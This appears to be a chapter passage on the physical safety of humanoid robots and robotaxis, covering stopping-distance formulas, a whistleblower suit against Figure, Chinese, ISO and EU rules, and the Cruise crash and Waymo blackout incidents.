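S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is the distance the person walks between the moment of detection and the moment the robot stands still. S_r is the distance the robot travels before it begins to brake, and S_s is the distance it travels while braking. The other terms are allowances: C for how far a hand or arm can reach into the zone before the sensor detects it, and Z_d and Z_r for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. Without the allowances, and for a robot that brakes evenly, the formula becomes

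S = v_h(t_r + t_b) + v_r·t_r + ½·v_r·t_b

where v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, t_r is the reaction time and t_b is the braking time.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the usual assumption in machine safety, while the robot approaches at 1.5 metres per second. The system takes 0.2 seconds to react and the robot takes another 0.5 seconds to brake. In that time the person covers 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 metres. The robot covers 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 metres before braking and ½ × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.375 metres while braking. The gap must therefore be about 1.8 metres. If the robot is 1.8 metres tall and may fall towards the person, the gap doubles. The table also includes a human supervisor who takes a full second to press the button.

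| Who triggers the stop | Person walks | Robot travels | Fall | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor, after 0.2 s; robot stays up | 1.12 m | 0.68 m | none | 1.8 m |
| Sensor, after 0.2 s; robot falls forwards | 1.12 m | 0.68 m | 1.8 m | 3.6 m |
| Supervisor, after 1 s; robot stays up | 2.40 m | 1.88 m | none | 4.3 m |
| Supervisor, after 1 s; robot falls forwards | 2.40 m | 1.88 m | 1.8 m | 6.1 m |

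The figures for falls are, if anything, too low. A rigid robot of that height takes about a second to fall to the floor from a lean of 10 degrees, and a person who kept walking would cover another 1.6 metres in that time. Most people would stop if they saw a robot falling towards them, but safety calculations do not normally rely on that.

Public demonstrations often leave much less room than the 3.6 metres in the example. On 31 January 2026 the Chinese carmaker XPeng showed its humanoid IRON to a crowd at a shopping mall in Shenzhen. The 70 kg, 173 cm robot twisted its back, toppled over and landed on its face. Futurism's *I Get Knocked Down* reports that someone was near enough to break its fall and that it took three people to drag the robot away.

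The formula also doesn't account for parts that come off the robot. In October 2026 Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip in a kung fu demonstration in Hangzhou, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). Unitree had not commented when the article appeared. The company advertises a robot that can kick in a car door. A gap that allows only for walking and falling may be too small for a machine that powerful.

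### The lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, a robot safety engineer who had worked at Amazon, joined Figure in the autumn of 2024 and became its head of product safety. The company dismissed him in September 2025. He sued on 21 November in the federal court for the Northern District of California, as Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports. The account below comes from his complaint, mainly as Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* summarises it. No court had tested his claims at that point.

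Gruendel says that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing risks. The only other person responsible for workers' safety was an outside contractor with a background in chip manufacturing. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, and its chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved his safety plan but told him they disliked written product requirements. The company later scaled back a detailed safety plan after prospective investors had seen and liked it, and Gruendel warned that this "could be interpreted as fraudulent".

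In July 2025 he measured how hard the Figure 02 robot could hit. He reports forces twenty times the threshold of pain and, by his calculation, more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. If the figures are right, the robot would have to move far more slowly to work next to people under power and force limiting, which keeps contact below the level of pain. In the simple spring model that engineers use for such impacts, peak force is proportional to speed, so the robot would have to move at a twentieth of the speed to hit with a twentieth of the force. A hand that strikes at 4 metres per second would have to slow to 20 cm per second, which is too slow for much of what the company wants to sell.

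Gruendel wrote to Adcock that the robot could cause severe permanent injury and, by his account, got no reply. He then told Edelberg that the company had to move staff away from the robots immediately. He also describes a malfunction in which a robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee standing beside it and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep in the steel door. He pushed for an emergency stop for the robots in the workplace, and the company cooperated at first but then more or less gave up. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post about the filing, adds that the company dropped certification of the emergency stop and removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

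Figure rejects Gruendel's allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed him "for poor performance" and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says that when Figure dismissed him, it cited a change in business direction. He had received a raise of $10,000 a year and a warm review weeks before. That makes poor performance harder to believe, though managers do sometimes praise an employee and then change their minds. Mike Kalil points out that Gruendel praised Figure's "safety-forward approach" on LinkedIn on 30 June 2025, which counts somewhat against him. But that post was about the robot's battery, and an employee writing publicly about his employer has good reason to be polite.

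Gruendel is asking for damages and a jury trial, according to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* Figure had not filed a response when Kalil wrote his post. It is unclear whether the court has since ruled or the two sides have settled. Even a verdict might not establish how dangerous the robots are, because the suit is about retaliation and wrongful dismissal. A jury could decide that Figure had a lawful reason to dismiss Gruendel even if all his measurements were correct. The measurements are easier to check, since the impact test should have left data, and the messages and the refrigerator door may still exist.

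### Who can halt a test

Gruendel was head of product safety, but press accounts of the complaint describe him writing to executives and don't suggest that he could order testing to stop. If he couldn't, that authority lay with Adcock and Edelberg, who were also responsible for getting a product to market. The company was raising money at a valuation of $39 billion that year, and a halt would have been awkward. Executives in that position may sincerely care about safety and still find a reason to keep testing.

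A developer can sensibly divide this authority among three roles. Whoever stands next to the robot should be able to end a run immediately, without asking anyone, because an unnecessary stop usually wastes only a few minutes. The head of safety should be able to suspend a whole series of tests until engineers have dealt with a particular hazard. A suspension can delay work by weeks, and safety staff can be too cautious, so a senior executive needs the power to overrule it, but only in writing and with reasons. Having to sign such a statement will probably make the executive read the test report before letting staff keep working beside a robot that has, for example, just dented a steel door.

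This works only if the head of safety can use the power without losing their job. The chief engineer should therefore not decide the head of safety's pay or dismissal, and if the chief executive is pressing for a launch, the board is better placed to decide. Companies also need to record near misses. Gruendel says that Figure had no system for tracking them, and without one, each malfunction looks like an isolated oddity to the people who could call a halt.

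REK's accident also suggests a control at the start of a test. Liv had to ask his colleagues what they had run, so at least one senior person in the room apparently did not know which program was about to move the robot. A rule that one named person starts every program, after checking that the robot's feet are on the floor, would have added seconds to the test. In Beijing, the staff evidently wanted to stop the robot and needed nobody's permission, but they ended up trying to hold it down by hand.

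## State rules for humanoids: China's identity codes, the ISO draft and the EU Machinery Regulation

A robot maker can overrule its own safety staff but not rules set outside the company. China began registering humanoids under a national identity code in May 2026. ISO is drafting a safety standard for robots that have to balance. The EU's new Machinery Regulation will apply to humanoids, as well as to chainsaws and car lifts, from 20 January 2027. Humanoids thrashed about in 2025 and 2026, so a fair test of any of these rules is whether it would help someone stop such a robot or keep people out of its reach.

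### A 29-character code for every robot

On 22 May 2026 a standards committee backed by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched a platform for managing humanoids throughout their lifecycle, according to Trivium China's *Humanoid robots get ID cards* (2026). The committee also published an accompanying standard. Global Times' *‘ID cards’ for humanoid robots to strengthen domestic industry* (2026) reports that every humanoid is to have an unalterable identity code that stays with it from manufacture to scrapping. The Beijing government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) adds that physical ID cards should follow.

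The code has 29 characters: two for the country, four for the company, six for the model and 17 for the individual robot, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026). It therefore identifies a robot but contains nothing about its condition or location. Anyone who meets a humanoid in the street can scan the code with a phone and see the robot's maker, model and production date, according to Guangming Daily (2026).

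The duties that come with the code change over a robot's life, according to Xinhua's Chinese service. The manufacturer must run a quality-control system for the whole production process. Anyone who sells or uses a humanoid in China must have it on file in the product information system. A workshop that replaces a key part needs authorisation and must relink the robot to its code and repeat the tests. Before a robot is recycled, its stored data must be erased and every link to its accounts and records cancelled.

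Global Times reported on launch day that more than 100 companies had joined and that over 28,000 robots, of more than 200 models, already had codes. That is an average of about 140 robots per model. Xinhua's Chinese service gave the same figures on 9 June, so they probably date from the launch. In July the ministry counted more than 400 Chinese humanoid models, according to eWeek's *China Proposes 100+ Humanoid Robot Standards by 2028*, about twice as many as had codes in early June. Some of the models without codes may be prototypes that nobody sells.

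Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the committee, gave liability as one reason for the system. He argued that without trustworthy real-time data, it is hard to tell after an accident whether the user mishandled the robot or the robot was defective. An identity code does not settle that question, but an investigator can use it to find out whom to ask. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* claims that the system also logs joint wear, battery status and the history of the robot's AI training. Neither Xinhua nor Global Times mentions such logging, but Xie's remark suggests that the committee at least wants something like it. Even these data would often not be enough, because records of joint wear do not explain why a mechanically sound robot kicked.

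Registration is more useful for recalls. According to Xinhua, manufacturers must recall robots when they discover a common defect, and nobody may refurbish and resell scrapped ones. If a batch of ankle motors seizes, the maker can look up the affected robots instead of relying on owners to hear about the defect.

But a valid code does not make a robot easier to stop. Yu Xiuming, vice president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told Global Times that the scheme would keep humanoids under control across fields, industries and job positions, evidently meaning administrative control. Neither his remarks nor Xinhua's reports mention a way to switch a robot off remotely. At the Beijing conference, visitors could only have used a code to find out who built the robot on the floor.

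It is also unclear how binding the scheme is. Xinhua describes a strict rule of "no code, no market access", but its Chinese service is more cautious and writes that the task now is to turn a "paper standard" into an industry norm. The Chinese service reports that cities including Beijing, Wuhan, Chengdu and Ningbo, together with more than 30 leading companies, have signed agreements to promote the system, and that Unitree has connected all its robots. Neither report cites a law or a penalty. The market ban may be only an aim for now, since cities would have little need to sign agreements promoting a rule that was already law everywhere.

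The code is part of a larger plan. In February 2026 China published a framework for humanoid standards with six pillars, one of which is safety and ethics, and it now proposes to write more than 100 standards by 2028, according to eWeek. A framework like this settles which standards to write, while the figures an engineer needs, such as the maximum contact force or the distance from an audience, belong in the individual standards. The lifecycle standard requires quality control in production and new tests after a major repair, both of which could catch a faulty robot before it reaches anyone.

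### The gap between three older standards

A humanoid that carries crates through a warehouse does the work of a robot arm and a driverless truck, and it may look like a service robot. BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, the British standards body's copy of the proposal for a new standard, explains why none of the international standards for these three machines fits it. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and their installation, but not the risks of a robot that moves around. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, but excludes machines that have to balance. ISO 13482 covers service robots, but does not address industrial settings.

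A maker could apply ISO 10218 to the humanoid's arms and parts of ISO 3691-4 to its travel, but would still have no standard covering the risk of the whole machine falling on someone. ISO's draft standard for other mobile industrial robots also excludes self-balancing machines.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition doesn't depend on the number of legs, so it can include four-legged robots and robots that balance on two wheels. It would exclude a human-shaped torso on a broad wheeled base that stands safely with the power off, even if its maker sells it as a humanoid.

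The draft applies only in industrial environments, meaning workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It doesn't cover homes, hospitals or military use. It also excludes robots whose operator has sole control of their speed and direction, but it would cover a humanoid that mostly walks by itself and takes occasional orders. Even in factories, it leaves out some hazards, including work in freezers and loads such as molten metal.

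Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 is to cover its integration into a workplace. Much of a humanoid's safety depends on that integration, because a robot that is harmless in a fenced aisle can be dangerous beside a packing table. With only Part 1, a factory's operators would have to work out for themselves how far to keep people from the robot.

Work on the standard is roughly a third of the way through its timetable. ISS's *ISO/WD 25785-1*, a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, lists the standard as a working draft on 21 June 2025. In *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which points to publication in mid-2028. In June 2026 ISO listed the text as a committee draft, the stage at which committee members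 begin to comment. National standards bodies normally vote on a later draft before publication, and a dispute at that point can delay it by months.

An ISO standard is voluntary, though a customer can write it into a contract and an insurer can ask for it. It can carry more weight in Europe if it becomes a "harmonised" standard, which means the European Commission has published its reference for that purpose. A machine that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. *Robotics*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, records that a European committee took up the ISO text as its own project in January 2026. If the finished standard is harmonised, following it could make it much easier for a maker to show that a humanoid complies with European law.

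### What the EU will require from January 2027

That law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. The manufacturer must assess the machine's risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and meet a long list of health and safety requirements. The manufacturer then signs a declaration and puts the CE marking on the machine.

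For most machines, the manufacturer does all this without an outside examiner. Six categories always need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Vehicle lifts are one of them, and two concern machine learning. A humanoid would qualify under the category for machines with built-in systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and ensure safety functions. The notified body can examine a specimen of the model, audit the maker's quality system or check each unit, but it assesses only the robot's self-evolving safety systems.

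Whether a humanoid belongs in this category depends on two terms. One is "safety function", which the regulation defines as a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A network that recognises people and stops the robot clearly qualifies, and so does a stoppability monitor like that of Sun and colleagues. The network that makes the robot walk is harder to classify. Its maker will describe it as a means of locomotion, but it also keeps a 70 kg robot from falling on a bystander.

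The regulation does not define the other term, "self-evolving". Most makers train their networks before sale, and a maker that then freezes the network can argue that nothing in the robot evolves, so no outsider has to assess it. That argument is strong on the wording alone but less convincing as safety policy, because a frozen network can be as hard to inspect as one that keeps learning, and it can fail in the same way when the robot hangs from a crane.

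The Machinery Regulation limits machines that keep learning, whether or not an outsider assesses them. The control system must not let the machine act beyond its defined task and space of movement. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. It must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year so that authorities can check it. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A humanoid that learned to walk faster on the job would therefore need a speed limit that its learning could not raise.

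The EU Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. Connecting another device must not make the machine dangerous. The maker has to identify and protect the software on which safety depends. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in that software, legitimate or not, and a log of the versions uploaded must remain available for five years. After an accident, an inspector could at least check whether the owner had changed the software.

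The regulation requires what it calls autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function, where relevant. This function lets a person receive information and remotely stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. It must allow no other actions, and it must allow these only while the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or through a camera. The machine must not be able to operate when the function is switched off.

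This puts the person on the loop. The supervisor doesn't have to watch a screen constantly, because the machine must alert them to danger and, under a separate provision, designers should avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. The machine must also perform its safety functions by itself when the supervisor gives an order, so a remote command to start should not override a scanner that has detected a child. To protect people nearby, the machine must work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk assessment.

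A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a set time. The last condition effectively makes a heartbeat signal a legal requirement, though the regulation does not specify the time limit.

Some of the regulation's older wording suits fixed machines such as lathes better than humanoids. Machines must be stable enough not to overturn or fall, and if their shape does not allow this, they must be anchored, which would prevent a humanoid from doing its job. The emergency stop must work "without creating additional risks", a difficulty Prather and Keller also found in other safety standards. The regulation does allow some flexibility. The rule that power must go off after a stop does not apply to the travelling function of mobile machines, so a humanoid may presumably keep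 its leg motors powered while it stands. Where the state of the art does not permit a maker to meet an objective, the machine must come as close to it as possible. The maker first decides how close is possible, though an authority or a court may disagree after someone has been hurt.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would originally have applied to many of the same machines. Under changes the EU made in July 2026, the requirements for high-risk AI in products start on 2 August 2028, and for machinery they will come through the Machinery Regulation instead of directly from the AI Act. The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by the same date and reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as human oversight, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents.

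The change was contentious. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, notes that the amendment came at short notice. EUROGIP, a French organisation for occupational risk, reports that lawmakers wanted to reorganise the duties, not remove them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The machinery rules will apply without the additions on AI for about a year and a half from January 2027, and probably without the ISO standard for most of that time.

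### One robot in a factory, another at a show

Suppose a maker delivers two identical humanoids in spring 2027. A car-parts factory buys one to carry crates on its own. An events company hires the other to dance in a shopping centre, where a handler steers it by remote control.

| | Factory robot | Show robot |
|---|---|---|
| China | Identity code, registration, tests after major repairs, recall for common defects | The same; visitors can also scan the code |
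| European Union | CE marking; supervisory function where relevant; closed zone, detection of people, or both | CE marking; automatic stop when the control signal fails |
| United States | No general counterpart to the CE marking; the employer must protect workers | The employer must protect the handler; the audience depends mainly on local rules and on liability law |
| ISO 25785-1, once published | Covers the robot | Does not cover it |

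The show robot performs in front of people without safety training, including small children, yet the more specific rules mostly cover the factory robot. ISO's draft excludes the show robot both because the public is present and because a person steers it. ISO points to ISO 13482 for robots outside industry, but that standard is for service robots and gives the events company little help with a dancing robot that can fall into the front row.

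China's lifecycle standard imposes much the same duties for both robots, since the registration rule covers every humanoid sold or deployed in the country. If the factory later rents its robot out for a company party, the robot keeps the same 29-character code, which does not show that it now works among guests. General laws on workplaces and public events also apply, but they were not written with humanoids in mind.

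Under the EU Machinery Regulation, member states may not prevent the display of a non-compliant machine at trade fairs, demonstrations and similar events if a visible sign states that it does not comply and is not yet for sale. Demonstrations also require adequate measures to protect people, though the regulation sets no minimum distance from the machine. A maker could use this exception to show a prototype, but an events company that rents out the same humanoid every weekend probably could not. The exception covers only machines that are not yet on the market, and supplying a machine for use in the course of business counts as making it available on the market.

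The regulation also exempts equipment made specifically for fairgrounds and amusement parks, but this doesn't cover a general-purpose humanoid. The events company could take on the manufacturer's duties itself, because they apply to anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine. Loading a routine of side flips that the manufacturer never planned for may count as one if the robot then needs extra protective measures to stay stable.

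American law starts from the workplace, so the factory must protect its workers. The events company at the shopping centre owes the same duty to its handler, who is an employee. Shoppers are not employees, so they depend on the venue, on state and local rules, and on the possibility that an injured person will sue the company or the maker. The possibility of a lawsuit can make a company careful, particularly if its insurer asks questions, but it does not oblige anyone to test the stop button before the show.

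### Whether early rules freeze the design

Critics of early regulation argue that it fixes a technology in the form it had when officials wrote the rules. Humanoids are a plausible example. Suppose a standard required every emergency stop to cut the power at once, as would be reasonable for many robot arms. Humanoids would still fall over when stopped, because the standard would rule out the balancing stops that Long and colleagues are developing. Correcting the rule would also be slow, since a standard can take three years to write.

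Cost is part of the same objection. If an outside assessment cost 70,000 euros, to take an invented figure, it would add 500 euros to each robot for a maker that sells 140 of a model, the current Chinese average, but only 7 euros for one that sells 10,000. Large companies can bear the expense more easily than small ones. A maker that has to pay for a new assessment after every change to a safety network will also make fewer changes, including good ones.

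A rule can prescribe a result and leave the method to engineers, as the Machinery Regulation mostly does. It requires an emergency stop that creates no additional risks, and a learned controller that lowers the robot gently to the floor could meet that requirement as well as a brake could. The regulation exempts machines built specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories, so engineers can still experiment. Notified bodies must consider the needs of small firms when they set their fees. The Commission can also move a category of machine into or out of the group that needs outside assessment.

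A lack of rules can also hold a technology back. Without a standard for humanoids, a factory's safety manager may put the robot behind a fence, where an ordinary robot arm would often be cheaper. Wang Qizhou, a deputy general manager at Unitree, told Xinhua's Chinese service that lifecycle management is an important step from demonstration models to stable, useful products. He has good reason to speak well of a ministry's project, but a company that wants to sell thousands of robots benefits if buyers can trust them.

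On balance, the objection is persuasive against rules that prescribe a mechanism, but weak against a register or a duty to stop safely. Changing the stopping system on a model with 140 units also costs less than recalling 100,000 robots. But setting goals without a detailed standard has a drawback, because a small maker cannot be sure what will satisfy an inspector. Small makers in Europe will face this uncertainty until ISO finishes its work.

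Software updates are the hardest case for both sides. Requiring a new assessment for every version of the neural network that controls a robot's walking would leave robots running old software with known faults for months, but requiring none would mean that the assessor's certificate soon no longer matched the robot. The EU's definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, so an update planned from the start falls outside it, however much it changes how the robot moves.

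## Driverless taxi fleets: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2025

California requires operators of driverless taxis to hold state permits, which it can suspend at once. Hardly any such control exists for humanoid robots. The state suspended the permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, in October 2023 after one of the company's cars dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco. In December 2025, during a power cut in the same city, cars run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped in the streets because they sent requests for human help faster than staff could answer them. Both companies supervised their fleets through remote assistants, who worked in an office and helped when a car's software could not determine with confidence how to proceed, but did not drive the cars.

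### Twelve seconds at Fifth and Market

Cruise (2024) published two investigations of the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company dealt with its regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's cameras and sensor logs.

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side from a green light at Market Street. A woman was crossing on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She had walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in front of the Nissan. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking and later fled. The times in the table count from the moment the Cruise car touched her.

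| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph (35 km/h); the Cruise car is doing 17.6 mph in the next lane |
| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan's roof |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| +1.78 | The car stops |
| +1.83 | The car moves off again with the woman underneath, and reaches 7.7 mph |
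| +5.8 | A mismatch in the wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| +8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet (6 metres) farther on |

The collision was probably unavoidable. To prevent it, the software would have had to brake at the moment the woman landed, and Exponent estimates that human drivers need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect. Exponent does find a weakness in the software, which predicted the paths of the Nissan and the woman but did not allow for a collision between them. Earlier braking might also have made the impact less severe.

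The dragging was avoidable. Just before contact, the woman lay so low that the car's lidar, a laser sensor, detected only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and classed the impact as a side collision. If it had classed the impact as a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop. Cruise had programmed the car to respond to a side collision by pulling over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its digital map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot and drove on.

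The software was wrong about where the woman was. It also lost track of her at times, but Exponent found that this did not affect the pull-over, because after a collision the software treats anything that is not a vehicle as a pedestrian. With a correct map, the car would presumably have stayed put even if it had lost track of her.

Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and then did not track them. The car stopped only because its left rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues the next day that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet, since the program allowed it to drive up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to pull over.

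Pulling over is the standard example of a car's safe state, but in this case the car dragged the pedestrian by pulling over. Exponent concludes that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

The remote assistants had almost no chance to intervene, because the car stood still for less than a tenth of a second before it moved off, and the incident was over seven seconds later. Cruise told the state that an assistant was connected while the car was moving but gave no input until it had come to rest. When Cruise interviewed assistants on 10 and 12 October, one in Arizona recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps", and another recalled seeing the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not verify these accounts, because one assistant declined an interview and the other did not reply. If the assistants remembered correctly, members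 of Cruise's support team saw that night what its executives learned only the next morning.

### What Cruise knew by morning

A contractor at the scene also photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. Someone told him to bring his phone to the office instead of posting the pictures in the usual chat channel, and he assumed this was to protect the woman's privacy. A 45-second video of the whole crash was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system didn't send an alert until 6:28 a.m., after it had processed the rest of the car's data.

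At 3:45 a.m., engineer Matt Wood worked out from the data in Arizona that the car had probably moved one or two car lengths with the woman underneath. He posted this in a channel with 77 members. Staff discussed it at 6:00 in a meeting of more than 100 people, and senior leadership discussed it at 6:45.

By then the leadership was preoccupied with news reports that blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. Cruise's press staff had been telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman. They kept saying this into the afternoon, although senior members of the team now knew it was untrue.

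At 12:40 p.m. the safety and engineering teams asked the leadership whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data did not justify it, given the fleet's overall safety record. Vogt called the crash an "edge case", engineers' jargon for a very rare situation. The record was good, as this was the first injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles. But those miles gave little evidence of how a Cruise car behaves after hitting someone, because that had happened only once, and the car had dragged her.

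### What Cruise told its regulators

Three agencies mattered most: the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for the cars; the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which authorises the taxi service; and the federal road safety agency NHTSA, which investigates defects. On 3 October Cruise's staff planned to show officials the full video and wait for questions, without bringing up the dragging themselves.

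At the NHTSA meeting, the video kept freezing on Wood's home connection. At least two participants said he once paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Before the meeting, a Cruise lawyer had described the car's second movement as the "biggest issue candidly". Nobody mentioned that movement at the meeting, though Cruise sent NHTSA the complete video that afternoon.

Accounts of the DMV meeting conflict. Most of the Cruise employees who attended said that Wood played the full video, with interruptions. California DMV (2023) states that the footage ended when the car first stopped, and that the DMV learned of the later movement from another government agency. A forensic check of Wood's computer could not determine which account was right. The video ran properly in the last meeting of the day, and the city's police, fire and transport officials noticed the second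 movement and asked about it. A Cruise employee who was also seeing it for the first time called it a "jolt of lightning". The DMV's officials therefore probably either did not see that part or, as some Cruise employees suggested, had looked away in shock.

Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, filed one day and ten days after the crash, although the agency requires a description of what happens before, during and after a crash. A paralegal prepared both reports with little oversight. Cruise included the dragging in its third report, filed on 3 November, after General Motors pressed it to do so.

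Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that anyone at Cruise had set out to mislead them. The best evidence for this is the video sent to NHTSA, since it would make little sense to hide from one agency what the company had just given to another. But the law firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it interviewed 88 current and former Cruise staff but no regulators. It also heard second-hand that an employee had said after the DMV meeting, "we dodged a bullet". The remark doesn't prove that anyone planned to mislead the DMV, but it suggests somebody realised the agency had missed the most important fact, and nobody called to correct it.

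### The state grounds the fleet

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October, 22 days after the crash and 11 days after it received the full video. The department gave two reasons in its order: Cruise's cars might be unable to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved in a crash, and Cruise's silence about the pull-over had made it harder for the department to judge whether the cars were safe. KQED's *California DMV pumps the brakes on Cruise driverless taxis in San Francisco* reports that Cruise learned of the decision at 10:30 that morning and said it would stop all driverless operations in the city.

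According to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the department can act immediately when there is an unreasonable risk to the public, and a suspension has no set length. Cruise could demand a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime, and police could impound any car that kept running under a suspended permit. SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024) reports that the CPUC also suspended Cruise's permission.

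San Francisco, where the cars were driving, had no such power. According to the City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision and reiterates call on CPUC to reverse* (2023), the city had asked the CPUC to impose safety requirements before letting robotaxis expand, and to phase in the expansion. The CPUC had authorised both Cruise and Waymo that August.

The DMV's order applied only in California, and even there Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver at the wheel. Cruise itself paused its driverless cars elsewhere, as it told NHTSA on 27 October. On 2 November it filed a recall of 950 driving systems and promised to install new software before any driverless car went back on the road. The engineers had wanted to wait for the fix on the first day, but the fleet had kept operating without it for three weeks.

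In January 2024 Cruise offered to pay California $75,000 to settle the CPUC's case against it. Smart Cities Dive reported that the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating. By then Cruise had cut 24% of its workforce, and 11 employees involved in the briefings had left. General Motors later gave up the robotaxi business. The $75,000 was trivial compared with losing the permit, so a regulator that can ground a fleet may hardly need fines to make a company take it seriously.

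### The night the traffic lights went out

On Saturday 20 December 2025 a power cut put out the traffic lights across a third of San Francisco, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

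The cars' software treats a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may still ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in a concentrated spike and a backlog built up. Because the assistant was in the loop for this one decision, cars did not move until they got an answer, and some waited in streets that were already jammed.

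Like the Promobot in Perm, the waiting cars were a hazard where they stood. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports from a later city hearing that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered the emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the electricity company PG&E where the trouble had begun. Waymo apologised and acknowledged that the surge had slowed the hotline that police and firefighters use to reach the company, so they had trouble getting through when they most needed someone to move a car.

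During the blackout, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It has since changed the software. Future Transport News' *Waymo reflects on operations during San Francisco power outage* reports that the confirmation checks were a precaution from the early days of the service, and that cars will now receive information about regional power cuts so they can make more decisions on their own. SiliconANGLE's *Waymo updates its fleet of driverless robotaxis to prevent future power outage* (2025) adds that they should also be able to pull over safely without overwhelming the assistants.

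### How many assistants a fleet needs

Two months after the power cut, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The cars provided more than 400,000 rides a week. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock provides 11,760 working hours a week, which is less than 106 seconds of an assistant's time per ride, even if no assistant is ever idle.

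Whether 70 is enough depends on how often the cars ask for help and how long each answer takes. The number of assistants busy at any moment is, on average,

A = N × r × s / 3600

where N is the number of cars on the road, r is the number of requests per car per hour, and s is the time an assistant spends on each request, in seconds. Suppose that all 3,000 cars are driving, that each makes one request an hour and that an answer takes 30 seconds. (The fleet size is Waymo's figure, and the other inputs are assumptions.) Then 3,000 × 1 × 30 / 3600 = 25 assistants are busy. If the requests are independent of one another, that number will usually vary by about five either way, so a staff of 70 would practically never be fully occupied.

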